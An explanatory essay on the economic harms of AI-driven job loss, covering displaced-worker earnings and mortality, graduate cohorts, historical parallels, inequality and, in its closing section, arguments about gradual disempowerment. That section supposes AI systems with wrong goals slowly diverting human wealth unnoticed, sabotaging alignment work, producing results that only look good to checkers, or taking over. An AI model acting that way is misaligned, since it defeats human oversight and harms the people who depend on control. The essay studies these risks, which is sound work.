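Comparing people who lost their jobs with people who didn't can be misleading, because firms often dismiss their weakest employees first. Economists therefore study mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses so many people that individual performance matters much less. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records to compare about 9,600 workers who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with about 14,000 who stayed. All of them had worked for the same employer since at least 1974. The study counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

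Six years after a mass layoff, these workers still earned about 25% less than expected, and their earnings had hardly improved since the third year. Their pay had begun to slip about three years before they left, as their firms got into trouble. Even former manufacturing workers who found a job in exactly the same industry earned 20% less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less.

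Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was a bad place to lose a job, especially around Pittsburgh. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the long-term loss would have been 30% smaller if the labour market across the state had been as strong as Philadelphia's. Five years after leaving their jobs, metalworkers were losing $11,200 a year in 1987 dollars, while people from finance and services were losing $2,530. Office workers displaced by AI might fare more like the finance and services group if other employers still want their skills. But the researchers left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania, so they missed many of the people who never worked again.

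In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) measured the same losses for the whole United States, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They added up each man's losses over 20 years, discounting later ones by 5% a year, so that $1,000 lost after ten years counts as about $614. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff when unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of his former earnings, or $84,000 for someone earning $60,000. When unemployment was above 8%, he lost 2.8 years of earnings, or $168,000 at the same salary.

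Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year, compared with 25% less for men who lost them in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still 15 to 20% for the first group and about 10% for the second. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects firms to wait for a recession before they replace staff with AI. If they do, workers will lose their jobs when the resulting loss of earnings is largest.

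These figures probably overstate the cost of a single layoff somewhat. Davis and von Wachter compared displaced men with men who stayed at their firms for that year and the next two, but some of the displaced men would have left or lost their jobs soon anyway. They also point out that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship, and they chose to study the kind that often does serious damage.

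### A minority bears most of the loss

The average loss from losing a job can be much larger than what most workers lose, because some lose far more than the rest. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern among people who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was only three months' pay, and about a quarter of the workers ended up better off, but a minority suffered catastrophic losses that raised the average loss.

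The workers who did best changed occupation, industry or region immediately, while those who did worst moved just as often in the end, but later and between unstable jobs. The two groups were similar in age, education and other recorded characteristics, and even people from the same job at the same firm could fare very differently. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no average loss among workers who had little or no time without a job, and large, lasting losses among those out of work for a long time.

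People with poor job prospects take longer to find work, so a long spell of unemployment may not itself cause their losses. If it does, AI could make the uneven pattern of losses worse, because fewer people can move quickly to a new job if other office jobs are disappearing too. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) find that the largest losses already fall on people who were vulnerable before they lost their jobs.

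Even people who find work quickly may have to accept worse pay. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. These workers earned less mainly because their hourly wages dropped and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid unusually well.

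Losing a job to technology seems to do more lasting harm than losing one for other reasons. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Goldman Sachs economists who followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980 and looked at the people who lost jobs in them. Over the next ten years, these people's real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many took more routine jobs that required less analysis and less contact with people, because the technology that had eliminated their jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

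### Health and length of life

Job loss can kill people. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania employment records to death records up to 2006. Men who lost long-held jobs in a mass layoff had a 50 to 100% higher risk of dying in the following year than expected. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the absolute increase is small. If 3 in every 1,000 would normally have died, the estimate implies 4.5 to 6. But 20 years later the men's annual risk was still 10 to 15% higher. If that lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Job loss close to retirement had little effect.

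To check whether the results arose because firms had dismissed people who were already ill, the researchers compared whole firms, counting both workers who stayed and those who left. Mortality was again higher at firms that had cut many jobs. The researchers also estimated that lower average earnings could account for 50 to 75% of the long-term increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25%. These shares rest on the ordinary correlation between income and mortality, so they do not prove that changes in earnings caused the extra deaths. American workers could also lose their health insurance along with their jobs, but the data did not cover insurance.

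Early research in Europe, where most people have health care whether or not they work, produced mixed results, and one study in Finland found no effect. A much larger study, *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2025), followed 590,823 Finnish employees from before the country's deep recession of the early 1990s until 2020. Those who lost their jobs through closures or mass layoffs had a 9% higher risk of death over the period. Deaths from suicide, alcohol and accidents were more common from the start, while extra deaths from cancer and heart disease appeared only later. Public health care therefore doesn't seem to remove the danger, although the Finnish estimate is well below the first-year increase in Pennsylvania.

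Recessions can nevertheless reduce deaths in the population as a whole. In *Lives versus Livelihoods* (2025), Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues compared parts of the United States that the Great Recession hit hard with parts it hit less hard. They estimate that a 4.6-percentage-point rise in unemployment, the size of the Great Recession's, cut annual mortality by 2.3% for at least ten years. About three quarters of the averted deaths were among people aged 65 or older, and cleaner air seems to have been an important reason for the decline. Half of the roughly 300 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the recession to increase mortality.

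The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. Suppose a town has 1,000 deaths a year and 3,000 of its workers lose their jobs. If their annual risk of death rises from 3 to 5 in 1,000, six more of them die that year. Total deaths in the town could still fall by 2.3%, or 23, mostly because old people are breathing cleaner air.

AI could harm displaced workers without giving everyone else cleaner air. The air improved because factories and traffic slowed down, but AI may displace people while the economy is growing. Better medicine could prevent far more deaths than job losses cause, but the people it saved would often not be the ones who lost their jobs.

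### Starting a career in a bad year

The research on mass layoffs covers people who lost jobs, but beginners who can't get hired are more like people who graduate in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) tracks male Canadians who graduated over a period of more than 20 years. When unemployment was 5 percentage points higher in the year they graduated, their initial earnings were about 9% lower. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. Over the decade, it came to about 5% of total earnings.

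Graduates recovered partly by moving from worse employers to better ones. Those with the best prospects, judging by their college and subject, caught up within two to four years. Those with the worst prospects lost 8% of their earnings over the decade and tended to stay at lower-paying firms permanently. One reason may be that changing jobs gets harder as people get older, marry and buy homes, so those who haven't reached a good firm by then may stop looking.

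von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that the effects on earnings tend to fade after ten to fifteen years. But they may come back. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, studied Americans who entered the labour market around the recession of 1982 and followed them to the age of 50. Their earnings had recovered by their mid-thirties, but fell behind again in their forties. They were also more likely to be divorced or childless, and from their late thirties more of them died, particularly of heart, lung and liver disease and of drug overdoses. If the higher death rate lasted for the rest of their lives, the class of 1982 would lose six to nine months of life expectancy.

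Schwandt and von Wachter didn't know where each person had started work, so they estimated the unemployment rate that people born in a given state and year would have faced. This keeps people who moved or stayed in education to avoid the recession from skewing the results, but it makes the estimates less direct.

After a recession, firms compete for the young people they passed over. If AI has reduced entry-level hiring in American offices, which is still uncertain, those jobs may not return. Graduates could then lack better firms to move to, and their losses could last longer than ten years. However, nearly every industry cuts hiring in a recession, while AI may close off only some careers. In that case, students could choose other careers before they graduate, which earlier classes couldn't do when a recession arrived without warning.

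### British workers in the Industrial Revolution

The machines of the Industrial Revolution eventually made workers richer, but many of the workers who lived through its first decades saw little of the gain. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. In Allen's 2009 paper of that name, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12% and the rate of profit doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

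In Allen's explanation, new machines increased the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income. Factory owners saved and reinvested much of what they earned. Once they had built up enough capital, they needed more workers to operate it, and wages rose. Some historians prefer other explanations, including rapid population growth and the cost of the Napoleonic Wars. Gregory Clark's wage estimates show more improvement in the early nineteenth century than Allen's do, so the pause in wage growth may have been shorter or less severe.

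The comparison with industrial Britain shows that a technology can increase output for a whole working life before most workers benefit. It also supports the concern about particular crafts, since hand-loom weavers went on competing with power looms at ever lower rates of pay. It is less useful for predicting how stagnant wages would recover. British wages recovered because the new machines needed people to run them. If AI systems can run the machines too, more investment may not raise wages. But workers in rich countries are much better protected than British workers were in 1840, when there was no unemployment insurance and most working men could not vote.

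### American towns and Chinese imports

American imports from China grew very quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. *The China Syndrome*, a 2013 paper by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American regions that made the same goods as Chinese exporters, such as furniture and toys, with regions that made other things. It estimated that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In the regions that faced this competition, wages fell, fewer people had jobs and more people claimed disability and other benefits.

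Most displaced workers did not move to growing industries or cities, although economists had expected them to. Autor and his colleagues found in 2021 that regions exposed to rising imports still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, although the rise had levelled off around 2010. They later followed individual workers and found that a region's employment can recover even if its displaced workers do not. The total number of jobs in these regions recovered mainly because young people and immigrants took new ones in shops, schools and health care. Former factory workers mostly grew older in the same places without regaining what they had lost.

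Finkelstein and colleagues cite research finding that counties which lost more jobs to Chinese competition had more fatal drug overdoses among working-age people and higher mortality among young men relative to young women.

The country as a whole probably gained, because imports were cheaper, including the parts that many American firms bought. The economists Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimated the overall benefit to Americans at about 0.2%. A gain that small is easy to overlook when it is spread over the whole population, but the losses were concentrated enough that they could ruin a town.

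AI could have effects similar to those of the rise in Chinese imports if it quickly undermines an occupation whose workers have no good alternative nearby. The losses should be easier to absorb, though, because office work exposed to AI is more common in large cities with many industries than in single-industry towns, and graduates have usually been readier to move than factory workers. But the rise in Chinese imports was mostly limited to manufactured goods and eventually slowed, while AI is spreading to many kinds of work at once.

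### Young and old, women and men

Young people have been hurt most so far. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 2% from November 2022 to June 2026, while employment of those aged 35 to 40 grew 11%. But among people who already had jobs and lost them to technology, older workers have usually suffered more. According to Lichtenberg, the Goldman economists found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other displaced workers. They switched occupations more easily and often moved up into more analytical jobs.

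The evidence on age is mixed. In the 1993 version of their Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues reported that losses depended only slightly on age and sex. Davis and von Wachter describe losses as larger at first for older workers, but persistent for younger ones too. Young graduates may also not escape as easily this time. Earlier software replaced routine work and graduates moved into analysis, but AI can do much of that analysis.

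Beginners may therefore be more likely to be hurt, but experienced workers who lose their jobs may be hurt more. A graduate who can't find work in accounting at 23 has 40 years to try something else. An accountant who loses a job at 52 may have a mortgage, children at college and skills that suit only one kind of work, but probably also has savings.

Women in rich countries are more exposed to generative AI than men, largely because they hold most secretarial and clerical jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that 9.6% of women's jobs in high-income countries were in its highest exposure category, compared with 3.5% of men's. But women also hold most jobs in nursing and child care, which are much less exposed. If robots improve as quickly as office software has, men in warehouse and driving jobs could become more exposed than women.

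It is hard to predict whether women would be hurt as badly as men. The best-known research on job loss and mortality covers only men. In research on the 1982 recession, women and non-white Americans who entered the labour market in a bad year lost less income in the long run, because more of them went out to work. But their deaths from heart, liver and lung disease rose more than those of white men. Schwandt and von Wachter suggest that working more to protect their income may have harmed their health.

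### Rich and poor countries

AI exposure is much higher in rich countries, where more people work in offices and fewer work on farms. The ILO puts the share of jobs with some exposure to generative AI at 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. The IMF, using a broader measure, puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries.

People in poorer countries may also get less of the benefit from AI. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that these countries will remain consumers of AI rather than producers, because the data centres, training data and research are concentrated elsewhere. They would then depend on foreign firms and pay them for the service. The argument is about who owns AI and includes no estimate of how much poorer countries would lose.

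Poorer countries could also lose exports. Many countries have grown richer by offering foreign companies cheap labour, first in clothing factories and later in call centres and software. If an American bank can answer its customers with AI for less than it pays a call centre in Manila, the Philippines loses the work. A rich country like the United States can tax those who gain from AI to help its own workers who lose out, but that revenue does nothing for the call centre workers in Manila.

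AI could also narrow the gap between countries. A district with one doctor for 20,000 people has more to gain from cheap medical advice than a city full of specialists, and the same is true of places with few teachers or lawyers. Much depends on whether people have reliable electricity and internet access, and whether the systems work in their languages.

### How average income can rise while most people lose

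Consider an economy of nine workers and one person who owns all the businesses. AI lets the owner produce more with cheaper labour.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each worker | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Income of the owner | $150,000 | $375,000 |
| Total income | $600,000 | $780,000 |
| Average income | $60,000 | $78,000 |
| Labour share | 75% | 52% |

Suppose AI raises the average income of a group of nine workers and one owner by 30%, but leaves each worker $5,000, or 10%, poorer. The owner could compensate every worker in full and still be $180,000 better off than before, but nothing in the market would make the owner do so.

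The result also depends on who owns the businesses. If each worker had owned 5% of them from the start, a worker's total income would have risen from $57,500 to $63,750. Wages and the labour share would still have fallen as they do in the table, but everybody would have gained. In practice, the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that households own, according to the Federal Reserve.

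A falling labour share is a warning sign of inequality, but it doesn't measure inequality directly. A highly paid AI researcher's salary counts as labour income, while the dividends from a retired teacher's pension fund count as capital income. Inequality can also grow while the labour share stays the same, if pay rises for a few people and falls for most.

### Could inequality become extreme?

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel take this reasoning to its limit in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated over time because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Wars, depressions and reckless heirs have occasionally interrupted the process.

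Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. When a country had plenty of machines and too few people to operate them, wages rose and the return on another machine fell, which limited the share of income that owners of capital could take. If AI and robots can do all the work, that limit disappears, because adding machines no longer requires adding workers. Nearly all income would then go to owners, so incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth, which is far more unequal than pay is today.

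After that, differences in saving and returns would compound. A family with $10 million that earns 8% a year and saves all of it would have about $469 million after 50 years. A family with $100,000 that earns 5% and spends half the return would have about $344,000. The first family would go from 100 times as rich as the second to nearly 1,400 times. Trammell and Patel also expect fewer interruptions to this compounding, since advanced AI could make the world more stable and give people more control over their wealth after they die. Poor countries, which attract investors mainly with their labour, could lose their chance to catch up. Trammell and Patel conclude that only heavy, globally coordinated taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

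Economists raised several objections to Piketty that also apply here. In 2015, Gregory Mankiw pointed out that rich families spend their money, divide it among their children and pay taxes on it. He estimated that these together reduce a family's fortune by about 7% a year. A fortune would then grow faster than the economy only if the return on capital exceeded economic growth by more than 7 percentage points, which it normally doesn't.

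Full automation could change that. If nearly all income came from capital, the economy would grow at roughly the return on capital multiplied by the share of income saved. With a return of 20% and half of all income saved, it would grow by 10% a year. The return would then exceed growth by 10 percentage points, enough for Mankiw's rich family to keep getting richer relative to everyone else. His objection is strong for an economy like today's but much weaker for the one Trammell and Patel describe.

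Matthew Rognlie, another critic of Piketty, argued that returns on capital fall as people accumulate more of it, and that most of the long-run increase in capital's share of income came from housing. Trammell and Patel accept that returns used to fall, because workers were scarce. The disagreement is about whether anything else would be scarce after full automation. If land or energy were scarce, their owners could become very rich, but the number of profitable machines would be limited. Workers would also keep some of the income if society reserved any jobs for people.

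Competition might also force AI companies to pass most of the gains on to customers. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. But AI companies' profits are only part of the income from capital. Even if AI services became almost free, the owners of land, power plants and robots would still earn money from those assets.

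Perhaps the most important reply is that people can get richer even as inequality becomes extreme. If an economy became 100 times as large, a family whose share of total income fell to a tenth of what it used to be would still be ten times as rich as before. But people who own nothing and can't sell their work would have no share of their own, and would depend on relatives, charity or the state however rich the economy was. Houses by the sea would also stay scarce even if other goods became cheap, and if very rich people bid for the same land as everyone else, rents could rise faster than other prices fall.

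Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows fairly directly if machines can replace people in nearly all work and governments don't intervene. The labour market of 2026 is far from that point, and most income still comes from work. Their argument is more useful as an analysis of where full automation could lead than as a forecast of the next ten years.

### What people lose besides income

In 1930 the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal shut down, and almost everyone in the village lost their work. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went to live there. The villagers did less with their free time than the researchers had expected, who thought they might turn to politics or reading. The number of books borrowed from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. Men lost track of the hours and walked more slowly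 through the street. Jahoda concluded that a job, besides paying wages, structures the day, brings people into contact with others, and gives them a status and a share in a common purpose.

The villagers were also very poor, which could explain much of their apathy. More recent research separates the effects of unemployment from those of poverty. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little else changed. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. Part of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to meet a social expectation.

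Job loss also affects workers' families and people who keep their jobs. Davis and von Wachter cite evidence that the children of displaced workers do worse at school. They also found that many people who still had jobs became much more afraid of losing them after the 2008 financial crisis. AI could cause the same fear even if it displaced few people, because workers in many occupations can see what it can do.

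Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping work, so the employer can wait it out if AI can keep most of the office running. Hazra and colleagues argue that AI weakens workers' bargaining power by making valuable skills plentiful, while investors, whose wealth doesn't depend on wages, are largely unaffected. They cite research on a freelance marketplace where weekly job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's release. A freelance writer who still finds clients in such a market is less able to refuse a low fee or an unreasonable deadline. The argument is weaker where labour is scarce, because firms that need workers can still lose them to rivals.

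### If people didn't need the money

Some people think a future with much less work would be a good one. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might work 15 hours a week and have to learn how to enjoy their freedom. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that work is bad for most people because it takes up their best hours, puts them under someone else's control and is often insecure. On this view, we should worry about job loss because people lose their income, not because they stop working.

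Retired people and lottery winners give this view some support. Many retired people are content without a job, and researchers who compared Swedish winners of large and small prizes found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. Unemployed people usually lose their income, routine and the respect of others at the same time, so their unhappiness is poor evidence of how people would feel if nobody had to work.

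But most lottery winners kept working and cut their hours only slightly. They chose how much to work while jobs were still available, and most retired people have a career to look back on. Nobody knows how a whole generation would fare if it had money but had never been needed at work. People might find purpose in raising children, sport, art or politics, as wealthy people without jobs have done for centuries, and unemployment might become less shameful once it was normal.

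For the next few years, the main question is what happens to people who lose work while most others keep theirs. Secure income would prevent much of the harm. If Sullivan and von Wachter are right about why displaced men died earlier, it might even prevent most of the additional deaths. It would do less for a 50-year-old who was proud of a skill that no employer wants any more.

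## Could economic harm grow into a permanent loss of human control?

Even a long depression is not an existential catastrophe as long as humanity can recover from it, but some researchers think AI could make recovery impossible.

### A collapse that builds up over years

Writers on existential risk from AI usually imagine a sudden event. In the best-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh calls this view of the risk the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

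The accumulative pathway starts with separate AI systems doing local damage, such as layoffs in one industry or faked videos before an election. The damage spreads through the connections between markets, governments and armies, and effects from different sources combine. People who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the news, for example, are harder to calm during a bank run. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next, until it can't survive a shock it once could have.

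Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an invented world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

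In this story, unemployment makes the blackout harder to survive without causing it, which is what Ord meant by a risk factor. Suppose each decade brings a 10% chance of a shock on this scale, and a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from one. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.1% a decade. If mass unemployment and distrust raised the chance of never recovering to 3%, the risk would triple to 0.3%, even though the shock was no more likely. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

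Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a crisis could reach every country, but not why people would never rebuild. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. AI could plausibly make other disasters worse in the way Kasirzadeh describes, but there is little evidence that a terrible decade would lead to a permanent collapse.

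### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Recovery would be much harder if people had also lost the means to bring it about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why governments and companies serve people as well as they do. People control these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people. A company that treats its staff badly loses them, a government that impoverishes its citizens collects less tax, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

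Firms and governments would no longer need people as employees, taxpayers or soldiers if AI could fill those roles. This could happen without any AI plotting against humanity, because each firm replaces its staff when its competitors do, and each government automates when its rivals do.

People would lose their wages first and their role in economic decisions later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process inside firms. Business becomes too fast for human managers to follow, firms that keep those managers fall behind, and people eventually lose the skills they would need to take back control.

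Culture could change too. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and groups whose beliefs stopped their members from working or raising children tended to die out. If AI systems produced most stories and arguments and provided most companionship, beliefs that were bad for people could spread without that check.

Politicians might stay in office but rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. Citizens might still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to serve.

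Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another. Suppose AI takes over most office work in a country and its government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. Restricting those companies would then mean cutting pensions. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on media that present automation as inevitable, so voters hear few arguments for limits. If the government imposes limits anyway, investment moves abroad. Voters could normally use the state to correct the economy, but these economic changes have already weakened its ability to do so.

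At the end of this process, people might be comfortable and richer than today but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI displaces labour and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. Absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, while relative disempowerment is a borderline case.

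### Is job loss a cause or a symptom?

Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, draws on this argument to suggest that job displacement might itself be an extreme risk. If AI replaced almost all human work, she argues, people could become so irrelevant that they have little control over the resources they need to survive. The economy might then serve AI systems so well that nobody maintains the farms and supply chains that people depend on. She says this assumes that AI becomes better than people at most mental work, that employers automate most valuable work, and that people lose high-level control of the systems that do it. She considers these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

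Katja Grace, who co-founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, sees unemployment and extinction as largely the same problem. She compares asking which one worries someone more to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. She expects companies to build AI agents that are better than people at everything and have their own goals, which she doesn't expect to be the right ones. She thinks these agents would outcompete people for jobs and in investing, politics and persuasion, and that killing everyone would be an extreme way of winning the same competition.

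Some readers objected that unemployment wouldn't cause the deaths in this scenario. A hostile AI system that launched nuclear weapons would kill people whether or not they had jobs. And if one person owned every machine in the world, that person's family would still eat, so humanity would not die out. Grace largely agrees. She thinks that losing work alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably not the end of humanity, and that mass unemployment and extinction could each happen without the other. But she finds it implausible that people would be unemployable and still keep their political influence.

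If people become powerless because they lose their work, keeping them in important jobs could reduce the existential risk. But if Grace is right that both disasters result from more capable agents with the wrong goals, protecting jobs would treat a symptom without removing those agents.

### What has to be true

Gradual disempowerment becomes an existential catastrophe only if a whole series of premises holds.

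| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all valuable work at least as cheaply as people | Rapid progress in office and software tasks; people still do part of the work in every occupation |
| Companies and governments hand over decisions as well as tasks | Some delegation; people still direct most complex work |
| Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Mixed evidence from countries that live on oil |
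| Owners, voters and courts fail to protect people | Conjecture |
| The losses reinforce one another faster than people can resist | Examples of both reinforcement and resistance; nobody has measured the balance |
| Nobody can reverse the result | Conjecture |

Small disagreements about each premise add up to a large disagreement about whether all six are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones above it were, the chance that all six were true would be about 12%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. Each premise also becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable and independent, so someone who expects very capable AI soon will tend to think most of them are likely.

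### Countries that live on oil

Oil-rich countries are the closest existing test of what happens when a government needs its people less. A government that relies on taxes has a financial reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A ruler with enough oil has an income even if the population is uneducated. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and many blame oil for their poor government and lack of democracy, a pattern known as the resource curse.

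Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" expect AI to have a similar effect. If governments and companies earned their money from AI, they would gain little from educating people, keeping them healthy or paying them. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same comparison, although it treats extinction as speculation. It describes a realistic long-term risk that large numbers of people will no longer contribute to the economy. Governments in rich countries are still far from depending on AI for their revenue. In 2022, taxes on all companies, not only AI companies, provided about 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

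Political scientists disagree about how harmful oil has been. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But a country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule this out with data from 1800 to 2006 and statistical models that allowed for lasting differences between countries. Andersen and Ross, who re-examined the study, report that Haber and Menaldo found no evidence of a resource curse.

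In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner conclude that any harm oil wealth does to democracy is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, and so did Indonesia. Smith and Waldner also think that oil money has recently helped some new democracies survive.

Oil-rich dictatorships differ widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000, and most people there remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they need to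 do so to stay in power, for instance when they face a credible threat of revolt.

A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, because it fears them or because they already control it. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service decades before it found oil, and it has saved much of the oil money for its citizens.

But AI might replace soldiers, police officers and officials, which oil never did. A ruler would then have less reason to fear a revolt. No ruler of a rentier state has been free of that fear, so the evidence from oil doesn't cover this part of the intelligence curse argument.

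Another objection, from a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about the idea, is that the scenario seems to require AI to stop improving exactly when it can do every job but isn't yet dangerous. If AI kept improving, a sudden takeover might come before the slow decline.

### Would the owners still be in charge?

If people own the machines, the income from them goes to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents this as the main objection to the economic part of the argument. Human wages might disappear, but shareholders would still receive dividends and could use AI to invest the money well. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make so many copies that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income heavily and give the revenue to people.

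On this view, a small group of owners, executives and officials would become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. The critic guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

A commenter raised a similar objection in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a co-author replied that he had little idea what the companies in his own portfolio were doing. Owners who understand so little may not notice when AI managers begin to serve other ends. The commenter answered that shareholders already know very little about their companies and still get most of the profits.

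Owners would probably notice that they were losing control unless it happened slowly. Suppose people start out controlling all the world's wealth, and each year AI systems divert 3% of what people still control to their own purposes. People would control 74% of it after ten years, 22% after 50 years, and about 5% after a century. No single year would look like a catastrophe. But the systems would have to keep taking a little for decades without taking everything at once or getting caught.

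The critic doubts that such a halfway state would last. People could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would probably either succeed or sabotage the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. The problem could persist, though, if the systems were neither hostile nor interested in helping and simply learned to produce results that look good to the people checking them.

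The point about owners is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it doesn't remove the existential risk. If a few hundred people controlled the machines and nobody could ever remove those people from power, humanity could permanently lose the chance of a better future, as it would under an unshakeable world dictatorship. For someone with no shares and no job, it would make little practical difference whether humans or machines were in charge.

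### Voters, courts and armies

Most adults in rich countries can vote whether or not they have a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a plan to put AI agents into corporations with human owners, answers fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The commenter who defended shareholders made the same point, asking why a politician wouldn't win by promising to stop state spending on AI projects if people were starving.

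Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voters need to know what is happening, and might get their information from AI systems that flatter them. A government also has to obey the result of an election, which it usually does partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to follow a leader who ignored it. If machines did their work, the result would bind the government only if whoever controlled the machines respected it.

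Property rights raise the same question of enforcement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) considers the hope that AI systems with legal rights would keep trading with people and respect their property. It argues that they would do so only while trade is worth more to them than breaking the agreement. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on how much that AI cares about them, and if AI remains a tool, they depend on how much its owners care.

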